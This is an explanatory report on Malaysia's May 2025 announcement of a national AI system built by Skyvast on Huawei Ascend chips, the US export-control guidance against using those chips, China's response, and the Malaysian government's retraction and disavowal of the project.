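# Malaysia's May 2025 announcement of a national AI system on Huawei Ascend chips, and its retraction

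## What was announced on 19 May 2025, and who was behind it

On 19 May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, launched what she called a national AI infrastructure, running on Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei a day later, and that a Huawei representative said the company had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. On 21 May the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) said in *AI-Powered Government Infrastructure Must Go Through Appropriate Due Diligence* (2025) that the government had not developed, endorsed or coordinated the project.

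### AI chips, Ascend and sovereign AI

The AI model behind a chatbot is a large set of numbers, and producing each word of an answer takes billions of multiplications. An AI chip does thousands of these at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. Companies use AI chips for training, which sets the model's numbers by running it over huge quantities of text, and for inference, which is running the finished model for users. Training a leading model takes thousands of linked chips and lasts weeks, while one server with eight chips can be enough to run a model. The best-known AI chips are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia, but officials and journalists in this episode used "GPU" loosely for any AI chip, including Huawei's.

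Ascend is Huawei's line of AI chips and the main Chinese rival to Nvidia's. In spring 2025 the newest model in wide use was the 910C. US export controls had reduced the competition it faced from Nvidia in China. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Chinese companies could not buy cutting-edge chips directly, and that the Trump administration had just stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip developed to comply with earlier rules. The Chinese start-up DeepSeek was reportedly running its models on the 910C. Even so, Huawei struggled to persuade China's big private technology firms to adopt the 910C in large quantities, according to industry sources in *Huawei's New AI Chip Finds Favor with ByteDance, Alibaba*, a Reuters story carried by Asharq Al-Awsat. The chips had hardly appeared outside China, so a deputy minister's claim of a national deployment drew attention well beyond Malaysia.

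The Malaysian project was called "full-stack" at its launch. The term normally means that one source provides every layer, from chips and servers to cloud software and models. Huawei has such a stack, which Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* describes as running from the company's silicon up to its AI models. The Malaysian project was "full-stack" in a looser sense, since its layers came from several companies and its language model came from DeepSeek.

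"Sovereign AI" means AI whose data, servers and operation a country keeps under its own control. The chips can come from any maker, and sellers from different countries have found the term useful. The news site Domino Theory calls it "somewhat of a buzzword" and names Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as its most outspoken advocate. Huang tells governments that Nvidia can supply the hardware for systems that local companies own, so that a country need not rent everything from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Nvidia already had such a project in Malaysia, a US$4.3 billion partnership with the conglomerate YTL. Teo defined sovereignty in terms of law and data, with networks "governed and protected under Malaysian law". By that test, as Domino Theory points out, it is hard to see how Huawei chips under a Malaysian operator would make the country more sovereign than Nvidia chips under the same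 arrangement.

### The companies and the memorandum of April 2025

The operator was Skyvast, a private Malaysian group. Its unit Skyvast Data builds and runs AI data centres and manages AI servers, according to VSTECS (2025), a Malaysian technology distributor that became its partner. Another unit, Skyvast Cloud, runs the cloud service that would give customers access to the chips. Lim Chee Siong, chief executive of Skyvast Data, spoke for the group at the launch.

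Skyvast's Chinese partner was Leadyo. Zhang Yifeng appeared at the launch as chief executive of "Leadyo Systems". Stock Analysis' *Guangdong Leadyo IC Testing Co., Ltd* gives the same name for the head of Guangdong Leadyo, so the two companies are very probably one group. Guangdong Leadyo was founded in 2010, has been listed on the Shanghai Stock Exchange since November 2020, and tests silicon wafers and finished chips for other companies. TechNave's *Malaysia launches first national AI infrastructure* named Skyvast and Leadyo as the developers and Huawei as "the main technology partner". Leadyo's contribution is less clear, because coverage of the launch did not say which part of the project it developed, and testing chips is a different business from designing them or building servers around them.

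Huawei's connection with Skyvast was public before the May announcement. On 10 April 2025, in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysian and Chinese companies and universities exchanged six memoranda of understanding on AI and cloud computing. One was between Huawei's Malaysian subsidiary and Skyvast Cloud. Malaysia's Digital Minister, Gobind Singh Deo, and the governor of the Chinese region of Guangxi witnessed the exchange. The minister's office published the terms the same day in *Malaysia-China Groups Synergise To Advance Digital Technologies* (2025). The two companies would create a "sovereign AI cloud infrastructure" using Huawei's Ascend GPUs, Kunpeng servers, cloud platforms and networking equipment. Skyvast would find the customers, in Malaysia and across Southeast Asia. In the release, the head of the National AI Office welcomed the collaboration as support for the office's work.

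Huawei Malaysia went further in its own announcement, dated 11 April and carried by Malaysia SME (2025), describing the use of Ascend chips with Skyvast as "the first deployment outside of China". Teo made the same claim five weeks later. A memorandum of understanding records an intention, though, and usually doesn't oblige anyone to buy anything. Neither announcement gave a number of chips, a price or a delivery date.

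Digital Minister Gobind attended the April event, and Teo, from a different ministry, attended the one in May. A third ministry, MITI, runs Malaysia's export controls.

### The launch

The event was called "Strategic AI Infrastructure: Trusted, Sovereign and Global". Bernama's *Malaysia Launches Region's First Sovereign Full-Stack AI Infrastructure* (2025) places it in Kuala Lumpur, while The Vibes' *Malaysia launches strategic AI infrastructure with global ambition* (2025) places it in Cyberjaya, the technology town south of the capital. Six days earlier the US Commerce Department had warned companies against using Ascend chips.

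The hardware on show was an AlterMatic DT250, an AI server with eight GPUs. Bernama, the national news agency, called the GPUs "high-end" but did not name their maker; Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia launches sovereign AI stack with DeepSeek and Huawei GPUs* identified them as Huawei Ascend chips and linked the launch to the April memorandum. The organisers said the server performed 20 per cent better and used 30 per cent less energy than "industry peers". These figures are weak evidence without the names of those peers or of the test.

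On this server Skyvast hosted a DeepSeek language model. DeepSeek publishes its models openly, so a company can download one and run it on its own machines without sending any data to China. Teo made this the centre of her case. The data would stay in Malaysia, Malaysians would manage the server, and Malaysians would build the AI agents, the programs that use the model to carry out tasks. Skyvast planned to sell access in two forms: finished AI services, and raw computing time on the chips. Bernama listed five early users:

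- the Prime Minister's Office
- the Ministry of Communications, Teo's own
- Permodalan Negeri Selangor Berhad, an investment company of the state of Selangor
- Cyberview, the company that manages Cyberjaya
- Universiti Teknologi Malaysia, a public university

All five are public bodies or close to the state. Bernama described them as already "onboard" but did not say what they used the system for or whether they paid.

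Teo also witnessed the opening of a Malaysia-China Trusted Data Zone between Cyberjaya and Lin-gang, a free-trade area of Shanghai. Skyvast Data operates the Malaysian end and Shanghai International Data Port the Chinese end. According to the Lin-gang Special Area's *China-Malaysia trans-border trusted data space unveiled* (2025), the zone is meant to make it cheaper and legally safer for businesses to move data across the border, for uses such as AI outsourcing, digital trade and joint research. That purpose is in tension with the promise that the data would remain "purely in Malaysia". Both could hold if the zone carries only data that its owners choose to send, but the launch reports set out no rules for what may cross.

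The largest part of the scheme was a site in Perlis, the northernmost state in Peninsular Malaysia. In January 2025, Sirage Skyvast Holdings and the state government's corporation had exchanged a memorandum for a 600-acre technology park there, powered by its own 1.6-gigawatt solar plant, batteries and a gas plant. *Bandar Teknologi Maju Perlis set to drive digital economy growth* (2025), from the national investment agency MIDA, gives the state's estimate of the investment as RM49 billion (about US$11 billion). In her speech, Teo called the Perlis data centre the largest off-grid one in the region. At the same event, Lim expected the park to be ready in about two years.

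Teo presented the project as a national one, calling the infrastructure "a strategic national asset" and its launch "a national declaration". According to the prepared remarks that Bloomberg reviewed, quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025), Malaysia would be the first to activate "Ascend GPU-powered AI servers at national scale". She also described the launch as groundwork for a coming National AI Framework, and safeguarding digital sovereignty as a core task of her ministry.

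Other passages fit a private venture better. Teo thanked Skyvast, Huawei and Leadyo for choosing Malaysia as their pilot country, as a host government would thank investors. W.Media's *Malaysia caught in crosshairs of US* (2025) reports that Zhang likewise said "we, and even Huawei" had selected Malaysia for its good relations with China, its chip industry and its skilled workers. Nobody at the launch is on record as citing a government contract, a tender or a budget line.

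The disclosed funding came from the companies. CRN Asia's *Skyvast's US$160 million AI infrastructure project draws govt clarification* reported US$100 million for the cloud infrastructure and the data zone, and US$60 million for GPUs. The state would be a major customer, because Skyvast and its partners planned to divide the computing capacity equally between the public and private sectors.

To reach those customers, Skyvast signed a memorandum of collaboration, again a statement of intent, on the day of the launch with VSTECS, a distributor listed on the Malaysian stock exchange that sells through more than 4,000 resellers. VSTECS became Skyvast's "national distribution partner" and agreed to develop packages with it for schools, banks, smart cities and smaller firms. The VSTECS announcement mentions neither Huawei nor Ascend. VSTECS shares fell 4.2 per cent that Monday, according to The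 Edge Malaysia's *VSTECS to commercialise AI and GPU solutions with partner Skyvast*.

### How large the plan was

Every account of the plan gives the number 3,000 and the date 2026, but they differ on what was being counted. Bernama reported "3,000 advanced GPUs", and The Vibes reported "3,000 chips" in a paragraph that is no longer on its site. Bloomberg, working from the prepared remarks, reported "3,000 units of Huawei's primary AI offering", which could mean either chips or complete machines. Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025) described 3,000 units of Huawei's "flagship AI servers", and Malay Mail (2025), citing Bloomberg, also reported 3,000 servers.

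The difference is a factor of eight, because the server at the launch held eight chips. Dividing the US$60 million for GPUs by each reading gives a check:

| If the 3,000 are | Servers | Chips | Spending per chip | Spending per server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chips | 375 | 3,000 | US$20,000 | US$160,000 |
| servers | 3,000 | 24,000 | US$2,500 | US$20,000 |

A price of US$20,000 is believable for a data-centre AI chip, but US$2,500 is too low, especially if it must also cover a share of the server. The calculation assumes that the US$60 million was to pay for all 3,000 units, which CRN Asia implies but does not quite state. Even if that assumption is wrong, the actual budget would have to be several times larger for the server reading to be plausible. Bloomberg itself later described the 2025 plan as a system of "3,000 Huawei Ascend AI chips", in a September 2026 story on Malaysia's renewed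 interest in Huawei for a government AI programme, which Deccan Chronicle ran as *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*.

Three thousand chips would have made a useful national facility, but a small one by industry standards. Huawei's own CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910C chips, so the Malaysian plan amounted to enough chips for about eight such systems. Oracle, the American software and cloud company, had announced a project in Malaysia with room for up to 131,000 Nvidia GPUs, more than forty times as many. These comparisons are rough because chips differ in power. Teo did not specify which Ascend model she meant, so nobody can work out how much computing power the 3,000 would have supplied.

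Most of the project had yet to be built. The reports of 19 May describe one server running one DeepSeek model on eight chips, less than a third of one per cent of the planned total. CRN Asia reported that the system would grow in stages from 500 units to 2,000 and then to 3,000 by the end of 2026, but its dates for the first two stages conflict, with 500 due "this year" and 2,000 "in 2025". Lim said Skyvast had identified the groups of data centres in Cyberjaya that the link with Lin-gang would connect. The corresponding link from Perlis was still being designed.

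## The US guidance against using Ascend chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, published its warning about Ascend chips on 13 May 2025. BIS claims authority over a chip that passes from Huawei to Skyvast, even if it never enters the United States, because of how Huawei designs and manufactures it. BIS's rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), cover American goods, software and technology, and also many foreign products made with them, wherever those products end up.

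### From the factory to the data centre

Under BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), the case against an Ascend chip depends first on its computing power. The US list of controlled goods covers advanced chips under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 3A090. The main test in 2025 was a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold was 4,800, which a chip reaches at 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The guidance concerns chips that meet the entry's limits and come from companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

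BIS then argues that the EAR cover such a chip even though a Chinese company makes it. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign product can fall under the EAR if its designers used certain US software or technology, or if its factory used equipment derived from them. BIS thinks Chinese chips of this class probably meet one or both conditions. The EAR also cover certain foreign-made goods that some companies on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, produce, buy or order. Huawei has been on the list since 2019.

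If the EAR cover the chip, Huawei and its manufacturer probably needed US licences to make it. BIS sees a "high probability" that licences were required to send the design files to the factory, to send the finished chips back to the designer, and to involve certain companies on the Entity List. It says that designing or producing the chip without a licence probably broke the rules, but does not assert that Huawei had none. Peter Lichtenbaum, a trade lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, points out in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) that such licences are generally not available for China.

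General Prohibition 10 (GP10) can extend liability beyond the manufacturer to anyone who later handles the chip. It bars a person from buying, selling, financing, storing, transporting, using or servicing an item subject to the EAR, among other things, if they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. The EAR also forbid negotiations to facilitate such dealings, so a company can be liable before any chip arrives.

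### How publication supplies the "knowledge"

A Malaysian buyer would normally not know whether a Chinese chip's production was licensed, but the EAR define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable. BIS gave companies that awareness, or at least made it hard for them to deny it, when it published its view that a violation was highly probable. Lichtenbaum concludes that a company may be liable if it deals in one of these chips and cannot show that BIS authorised its production.

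In practice, the guidance shifts the burden of proof to the buyer. BIS tells companies to ask their supplier, before they act, to confirm that both the transfer of production technology from the designer to the factory and the transfer of the finished chip back to the designer were authorised. A Malaysian company would have to ask Huawei for US authorisations that Huawei very probably does not have.

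BIS often creates knowledge in a similar way for a single company, by sending it an "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement. Nvidia received one about its H20 chip in 2025. Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes the guidance as in effect such a letter to the whole industry.

BIS named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples and said it would update the list as needed. Other Chinese chips over the threshold carry the same risk. The possible penalties are imprisonment, fines, loss of export privileges and "other restrictions". BIS promised not to act against anyone who obtains a chip solely to find out what it can do through technical analysis, such as destructive testing. A company running a language model for customers could not rely on this exception.

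### The press release and its rewording

BIS announced the guidance in a press release that originally went further than the guidance itself. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip 'Anywhere' Breaks Its Rules* (2025), the release stated that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violates US export controls. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) dates BIS's revision of the release to 16 May, three days before the Malaysian launch. The revised release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), is still dated 13 May but refers only to "alerting industry to the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips, "including specific Huawei Ascend chips".

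The rewording replaced a flat statement that using the chips was illegal with a warning about risk, removed the explicit claim that this applied worldwide, and narrowed the subject from Ascend chips in general to specific models. All three changes brought the release closer to the guidance, in which BIS bases its argument on what is "likely" and what "may" have happened.

The new wording did not change the legal position of a company in Malaysia. The guidance still addressed "all persons and companies in the United States and abroad" and still listed "use" among the acts that could lead to penalties. On 19 May, after the change, Crowell & Moring (2025) still told clients that the three Ascend models were off limits to both American and non-American persons.

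### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The press release also announced that BIS would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 and companies would have had to follow from 15 May. The rule would have required licences to send advanced chips to many countries, including Malaysia, and capped the volume that BIS could approve for each. Companies could have bypassed the caps by giving security guarantees. The rule would also have barred the large American cloud companies from placing more than 7 per cent of their global capacity in any one country outside the US and a few close partners. A May 2025 Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Oracle was on course to exceed that limit in Malaysia.

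In the same announcement, the US government dropped a limit on Malaysia's supply of American chips and warned the country against using the main Chinese alternative. Both measures served the Trump administration's goal of getting countries such as Malaysia to build with American hardware.

The rescission took another eighteen months. Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told enforcement staff in May 2025 to ignore the rule. A year later, it was still legally in effect, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). BIS formally removed the rule on 19 November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new regulation also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, but exempts companies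 with American headquarters or parent companies.

### How firm the legal ground is

BIS had used GP10 in this way once before. Lichtenbaum writes that the prohibition used to matter mainly after a company had admitted to an illegal export, because the company could then do nothing further with the exported goods until BIS gave it a waiver. That changed in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, when BIS began publishing a list of aircraft that had flown into Russia in apparent violation of US controls. BIS warned that "any person anywhere" who serviced them risked violating the EAR. The list, which grew to hundreds of aircraft, was meant to ground them by cutting off fuel, parts and repairs, including from companies outside the United States.

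This precedent supports the guidance, since both measures use the same definition of knowledge and the same list of forbidden acts. The evidence differs, however, because BIS listed particular aircraft whose flights it had identified, while for Ascend it lists product models and infers the violation from how factories generally make such chips. A company could in principle argue that its own chips involved no controlled American technology, or that the manufacturer had a licence. Only Huawei and its suppliers hold the records needed to check either claim.

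Lichtenbaum's main doubt is about how far GP10 extends beyond the chip. In meetings with industry groups, BIS officials said they would treat most activities connected with a listed chip as a GP10 problem. They gave two examples:

- supplying any part that another company will build into a server containing the chip
- updating software on such a server, if the software supports the use of the chip

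Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this "unclear". GP10 forbids dealings with the item involved in the violation, and a company that supplies a cable or a power unit for the server arguably does not deal with the chip. Lichtenbaum asks BIS to set out its interpretation and reasoning in an official document. The objection is persuasive for suppliers of ordinary parts, but it does not apply to a company that buys and uses an Ascend chip, because GP10 expressly covers both.

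A more political objection is that the United States is regulating a sale between two other countries. TNW's *Malaysia weighs Huawei chips for sovereign AI, Bloomberg reports* (2026) notes that no government had yet tested this claim of authority by publicly refusing to follow it. BIS bases its authority on the American technology used to produce the chips. That is enough under US law if BIS's presumption about the chips is correct, but it does not oblige Malaysia to enforce the American rule.

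### Who would be exposed in the Skyvast project

Suppose that the server at the Malaysian launch held eight chips of a listed model. GP10 would then apply to several parties besides Skyvast:

| Party | Example | Acts that GP10 covers |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Huawei or a dealer | selling, transferring |
| Buyer and operator | Skyvast | ordering, buying, using |
| Host | a data centre that houses the server | storing |
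| Lender | a bank that pays for the chips | financing |
| Maintenance company | a contractor that repairs the server | servicing |
| Customer | a ministry or university that rents computing time | using |

The customer's position is the least certain because BIS does not say in the guidance where use begins. Renting raw computing time on a chip looks like using it, but sending a question to a finished AI service involves the chip less directly. Signing an agreement before 13 May would have given Skyvast little protection, since running the server after that date is a separate act from ordering it.

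Teo did not name the Ascend model, so it is unclear whether the presumption applied. Huawei has also made smaller Ascend chips, and the guidance would not cover one below the 3A090 threshold. But an eight-chip server for language models more likely held 910-series chips.

American fines and prison sentences would be hard to enforce against a Malaysian company with no staff or property in the United States. Losing export privileges is a more serious threat, because suppliers would have to stop providing the company with items subject to the EAR, which include Nvidia's chips and much of the other hardware and software in a data centre. YTL, Nvidia's Malaysian partner, would risk far more by hosting a few Ascend servers than it could earn from them.

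Malaysia as a whole has a large stake too. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment in the country's data centres since 2021 at nearly US$100 billion. A company that gets into trouble with BIS can also lose business partners. When the US added seven firms to the Entity List in November 2026, in a matter separate from the Ascend guidance, Malaysia urged its data centre operators to cut ties with them, as Goh reported in *US AI chip blacklist* (2026).

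### China's replies

China's Ministry of Commerce objected at a press conference on 15 May, two days after the guidance appeared. Its spokesperson accused the US of restricting Chinese chips on "trumped-up charges" and promised "resolute measures" to protect Chinese companies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Urges BIS to Rescind Guidance Outlining Restrictions on Huawei Ascend Chips* (2025).

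The ministry responded to the reworded press release on 19 May, the day of the Malaysian launch, in its second reply. CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the ministry thought BIS had changed the language but kept the substance. The American law firms agreed. Beijing also complained that the warning undermined the trade talks held in Geneva earlier that month. Those talks had produced a truce in which the US cut its tariffs on Chinese goods from 145 to 30 per cent and China cut its own to 10 per cent (Fortune, 2025).

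On 21 May the ministry also warned that anyone "implementing or assisting in the enforcement" of the US measures would risk violating Chinese law, including the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (Wang, *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*, 2025). This law gives Beijing broad discretion to penalise companies for obeying foreign restrictions against China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens ‘Legal’ Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance*.

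A Malaysian company with business in the United States and China risked a penalty from BIS if it bought Ascend chips, and one from China if it cancelled an order and cited the guidance. The safest course was to avoid the chips without citing the guidance. China made its threat on the same day that MITI disowned the Skyvast project and pledged to comply with applicable export control laws.

### Status and enforcement by late 2026

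The guidance still appears to stand. The law firm Miller & Chevalier included the Ascend warning in its mid-2026 review of export controls, and a September 2026 Bloomberg story, carried by Deccan Chronicle, treats it as current US policy. BIS announces in the summary of its November 2026 regulation that it is removing the AI Diffusion Rule, but does not announce that it is withdrawing the guidance. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the regulation keeps the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, on which the guidance depends.

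BIS does not appear to have penalised anyone for using Ascend chips. The Bloomberg story mentions no case, but this is weak evidence because an investigation can go on for years before it becomes public. BIS also has some discretion over enforcement. In May 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it allowed a different group of data centres, which might have received advanced chips without a required licence, to keep using and servicing them "until further notice". The Ascend guidance contains no such allowance for companies that already run the chips.

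Malaysia was considering the Ascend 910C in September 2026. That chip is on BIS's list, so the doubt about which chips the Skyvast server contained would not arise again.

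## How the announcement was withdrawn

Teo Nie Ching's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei on Tuesday 20 May 2025, the day after the launch, when Bloomberg asked for comment. It gave no reason and does not seem to have published its own statement, since other outlets cite Bloomberg for the retraction. Fortune also contacted the office but got no immediate reply (Lionel Lim, *The U.S. is targeting Huawei’s AI chips*, 2025).

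### The sequence from 19 to 21 May

Bloomberg credits a local outlet, Malaysia-China Insight, with the first report of the project. Foreign technology sites soon reported Huawei's part in it. Zuhair warned in *Malaysia Becomes the First Nation Outside China to Deploy Huawei’s Ascend Chips* that Malaysia might be violating US export controls.

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded on X to a news report of the speech: "As I've been warning, the full Chinese stack is here." He added that the administration had rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule "just in time" and that the American stack had to be "unleashed to compete", according to Sherwood News.

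Huawei did not comment at first. A representative later told Bloomberg that the company had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none, and Huawei confirmed both to Fortune. On Wednesday afternoon, Bernama (2025) published MITI's statement that the project was not the government's.

Malaysia is twelve hours ahead of Washington in May. The times below come from timestamps on news pages, so "by" a given time means only that a reporter already knew of the event then.

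| Malaysian time | Washington time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 19 May, 12.39 pm | Mon, 12.39 am | First version of a launch report naming Ascend | The Vibes |
| Tue 20 May, by 9.04 pm | Tue, by 9.04 am | Teo's office retracts her remarks on Huawei | W.Media |
| Wed 21 May, by 5.48 pm | Wed, by 5.48 am | MITI disowns the project | Bernama |
| Wed 21 May, by 7.49 pm | Wed, by 7.49 am | Huawei denies selling Ascend chips in Malaysia | Lim |

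Sacks probably posted before Teo's office retracted the remarks. Lim writes that Sacks shared reports of the speech the next day and that the office retracted the remarks "later". Developing Telecoms's *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack* puts the retraction "shortly after" the post, and Malaysiakini's *Govt backpedals on Huawei AI rollout amid US-China tensions* gives the same order. But all three relied on Bloomberg for the retraction, and the Bloomberg text that the Taipei Times reprinted mentions the post first without stating that it came first. None of these reports gives a time of day for either event.

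Given the time difference, if Sacks posted first, he did so on Monday or early on Tuesday morning, Washington time. A post on Monday evening would also fit the date Lim gives, because it was already Tuesday in Singapore, where Lim is based.

### The wording of the statements

Teo's office withdrew her remarks without calling them false, and nobody flatly denied that Skyvast had Ascend chips. According to Bloomberg, the office withdrew only what she had said about Huawei, so her description of the project as a national asset still stood.

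Huawei's two claims could both be true even if the server at the launch ran on Ascend chips. Huawei could have lent the hardware for a demonstration, or a partner such as Leadyo could have bought the chips from Huawei in China and shipped them to Malaysia. The server carried the name AlterMatic, which makes it more plausible that another company supplied it, but there is no direct evidence for either explanation. Huawei did not rule out a later sale or disown its April memorandum with Skyvast.

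Another possibility is that the server contained no Ascend chips and the ministry had described it wrongly. Many reports identified the chips as Ascend, but they drew on few sources. Developing Telecoms attributed the identification to the Communications Ministry. TrendForce, in *Malaysia Unveils Region’s First Full-Stack AI Infrastructure, Reportedly Powered by Huawei’s Ascend* (2025), took it from Developing Telecoms and The Edge Malaysia. None of them reported an independent check of the server.

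Teo's office had removed Huawei from its account of the project, but a day after the retraction MITI described it as one "involving Skyvast Corporation and Huawei Technologies". MITI said the government had not "developed, endorsed, or coordinated" the project. The denial of endorsement is hard to reconcile with a deputy minister launching the project and calling it a national declaration, unless MITI meant formal approval. MITI also said that any AI infrastructure for the public sector would need legal, operational and "reputational" checks, which implies that Skyvast's had not passed them. But Bernama had already listed the Prime Minister's Office as a user, and MITI did not deny that government bodies were using the system.

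The ministry also pledged to comply with "applicable" export control laws and with "emerging guidance from global regulatory authorities". "Emerging guidance" very probably meant the BIS warning issued eight days earlier, but MITI did not name the United States. It gave special weight to guidance based on multilateral principles, with the World Trade Organisation at the centre, whereas the BIS guidance is a unilateral American measure. MITI then reaffirmed Malaysia's "sovereign right" to make its own policies. Washington could read the statement as a promise to comply, and Beijing as a refusal to accept American authority.

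That ambiguity was useful on 21 May, because China threatened the same day to act against anyone who helped enforce the US measures. No source establishes which ministry spoke first or whether either was responding to the other. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim also said that Malaysia remained "fiercely independent" in the US-China rivalry, according to Domino Theory.

MITI was more explicit two months later, when it answered a question from Wan Ahmad Fayhsal Wan Ahmad Kamal, an opposition member of parliament, about the government's internal review of Huawei chips in AI projects and its policy on adopting AI technology. In the written reply, published on 31 July 2025, MITI repeated that it was not involved in any AI project using Huawei chips. It added that private companies' choices of AI technology were "not subject to government control", as reported in Bernama's *Huawei AI Chip Project A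 Private Sector Initiative, Not Govt Backed*. As far as MITI was concerned, a Malaysian company could therefore still choose Ascend chips, at its own risk under American law. MITI's permit rule, introduced that month, covered exports, transit and transfers of advanced chips but did not bar companies from running Huawei's. In Bernama's account, MITI did not describe any review of the Skyvast project.

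### The edited news reports

At least one Malaysian outlet, and very probably two, removed references to Huawei's chips from their launch stories. The clearest case is The Vibes. A copy of its story on the news app Newswav includes a sentence announcing that Malaysia was the first nation to activate "national-scale Ascend GPU-powered AI servers", with 3,000 chips to follow by 2026. The Vibes' own page lacks that sentence, though the text on either side of it is the same. The page still includes Teo's thanks to Huawei, so the edit did not remove the company's name.

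Bernama's page reports the "first deployment of chips and servers" outside China, with an extra space before "chips". The claim makes no sense as written, since data centres everywhere have chips and servers. TechNave's report of the same remark had "Huawei chips and servers", and Developing Telecoms, which drew on Bernama, had "Huawei's Ascend chips and servers".

A quotation in Bernama's report also seems to have changed. W.Media had drafted a launch story based on that report before the retraction broke, and it printed the draft below its news of the retraction. In the draft, Leadyo's chief executive explains why "we, and even Huawei" chose Malaysia to launch an advanced GPU technology. The same sentence on Bernama's page refers instead to "companies like Leadyo Systems" and "advanced AI technology". W.Media may have taken its wording from another source, but it credits only Bernama. Some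 of the vague wording on Bernama's page may be original, because W.Media's draft also calls the server's eight GPUs "high-end" without naming their maker.

Bernama's story is datelined 19 May and time-stamped 4.21 pm on 20 May. If the stamp marks the edit, someone removed Huawei's name while it was still before dawn in Washington, and more than four hours before W.Media reported the retraction. The name had very probably gone by 7.27 pm, when the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET last updated Chee's *Malaysia Launches First Full-Stack AI Infrastructure In The Region* (2025), which cites Bernama and repeats the odd phrase about chips and servers.

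It is not known who, if anyone, asked for the changes. The Communications Ministry may have sent a corrected text, or editors may have acted on their own after hearing that Teo's office was withdrawing the remarks.

### Why the office withdrew the remarks

Malaysia had strong reasons to avoid a quarrel with the United States that week. The two governments began talks on tariffs and chip exports on 6 May, and Domino Theory reports that a Malaysian delegation was in Washington the week after the retraction. The Trump administration had imposed a 24 per cent tariff on Malaysian goods in April, then cut it to 10 per cent while the talks went on. It was also considering a tariff of at least 25 per cent on all imported chips. Malaysia sold US$16.2 billion of chips to the United States in 2024, almost a fifth of American chip imports, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia's MITI says govt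 not involved in AI project*.

Malaysia's supply of American chips was also at risk. US officials had been pressing Malaysia to stop the illegal shipment of Nvidia chips to China. Bloomberg had reported that the replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule would include chip controls on countries suspected of allowing these shipments, including Malaysia. A national system built on Huawei chips would have complicated that dispute.

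Direct evidence of American pressure appeared only in September 2026, when Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by Deccan Chronicle, that the US had "privately lambasted" Malaysia over the matter in 2025. The story did not date the rebuke, so it may have come after the retraction. American officials had time to call beforehand, since a full working day in Washington passed between the launch and the first reports of the retraction, but no source records such a call. Malaysian officials may also have acted without one, after seeing Sacks's post or learning that Bloomberg was asking questions. Some Trump officials took the reversal as evidence that the Ascend guidance worked as a deterrent, though they had an interest in crediting their own policy.

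Another explanation is that Teo mistakenly presented a private venture as a national one and her office corrected her. The project's private funding supports the first part, and the explanation fits MITI's statement well. But it fits the retraction poorly, because to correct that mistake her office would have withdrawn the word "national", and it withdrew the reference to Huawei instead.

Poor coordination between ministries could explain how the speech came about. The Digital Ministry had publicised the Skyvast memorandum in April, the Communications Ministry launched the project in May, and MITI then disowned it. BIS issued its warning after the Digital Ministry's publicity but six days before Teo's speech. Either nobody responsible for export controls checked her speech, or someone did and underestimated the American reaction. No ministry has said which. Poor coordination cannot by itself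 explain why the government reversed itself within a day, since governments often leave a muddled announcement alone until somebody objects.

Overselling and weak coordination probably led to the announcement, and concern about the American response best explains why Teo's office withdrew the part about Huawei so quickly. It is unclear whether that concern followed a direct demand from Washington.

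### Sacks's argument

Sacks cited the launch as evidence that China could now offer other countries a complete AI system, and argued that limits on American exports would push those countries towards it. On this view, the Diffusion Rule had nearly led Malaysia to choose Huawei.

The project's small size is a problem for this argument. In the same month, the Trump administration announced deals to ship American AI chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Bloomberg's report in Free Malaysia Today put the total at tens of thousands and probably more than a million, although the shipments still needed licences. Skyvast's 3,000 chips would be 0.3 per cent of a million. Even the Diffusion Rule would have left room for a project this size. According to Domino Theory, it would have allowed Malaysia computing power equal to 49,901 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027, and 3,000 H100s would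 have used about 6 per cent of that. The rule would have constrained projects on Oracle's scale, which is a good argument against it but does not explain why Skyvast chose Huawei.

Huawei also had few chips to export. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated that the AI chips Huawei produced in 2025 would have only about 5 per cent of the total computing power of Nvidia's. The estimate assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips, double the highest public figure.

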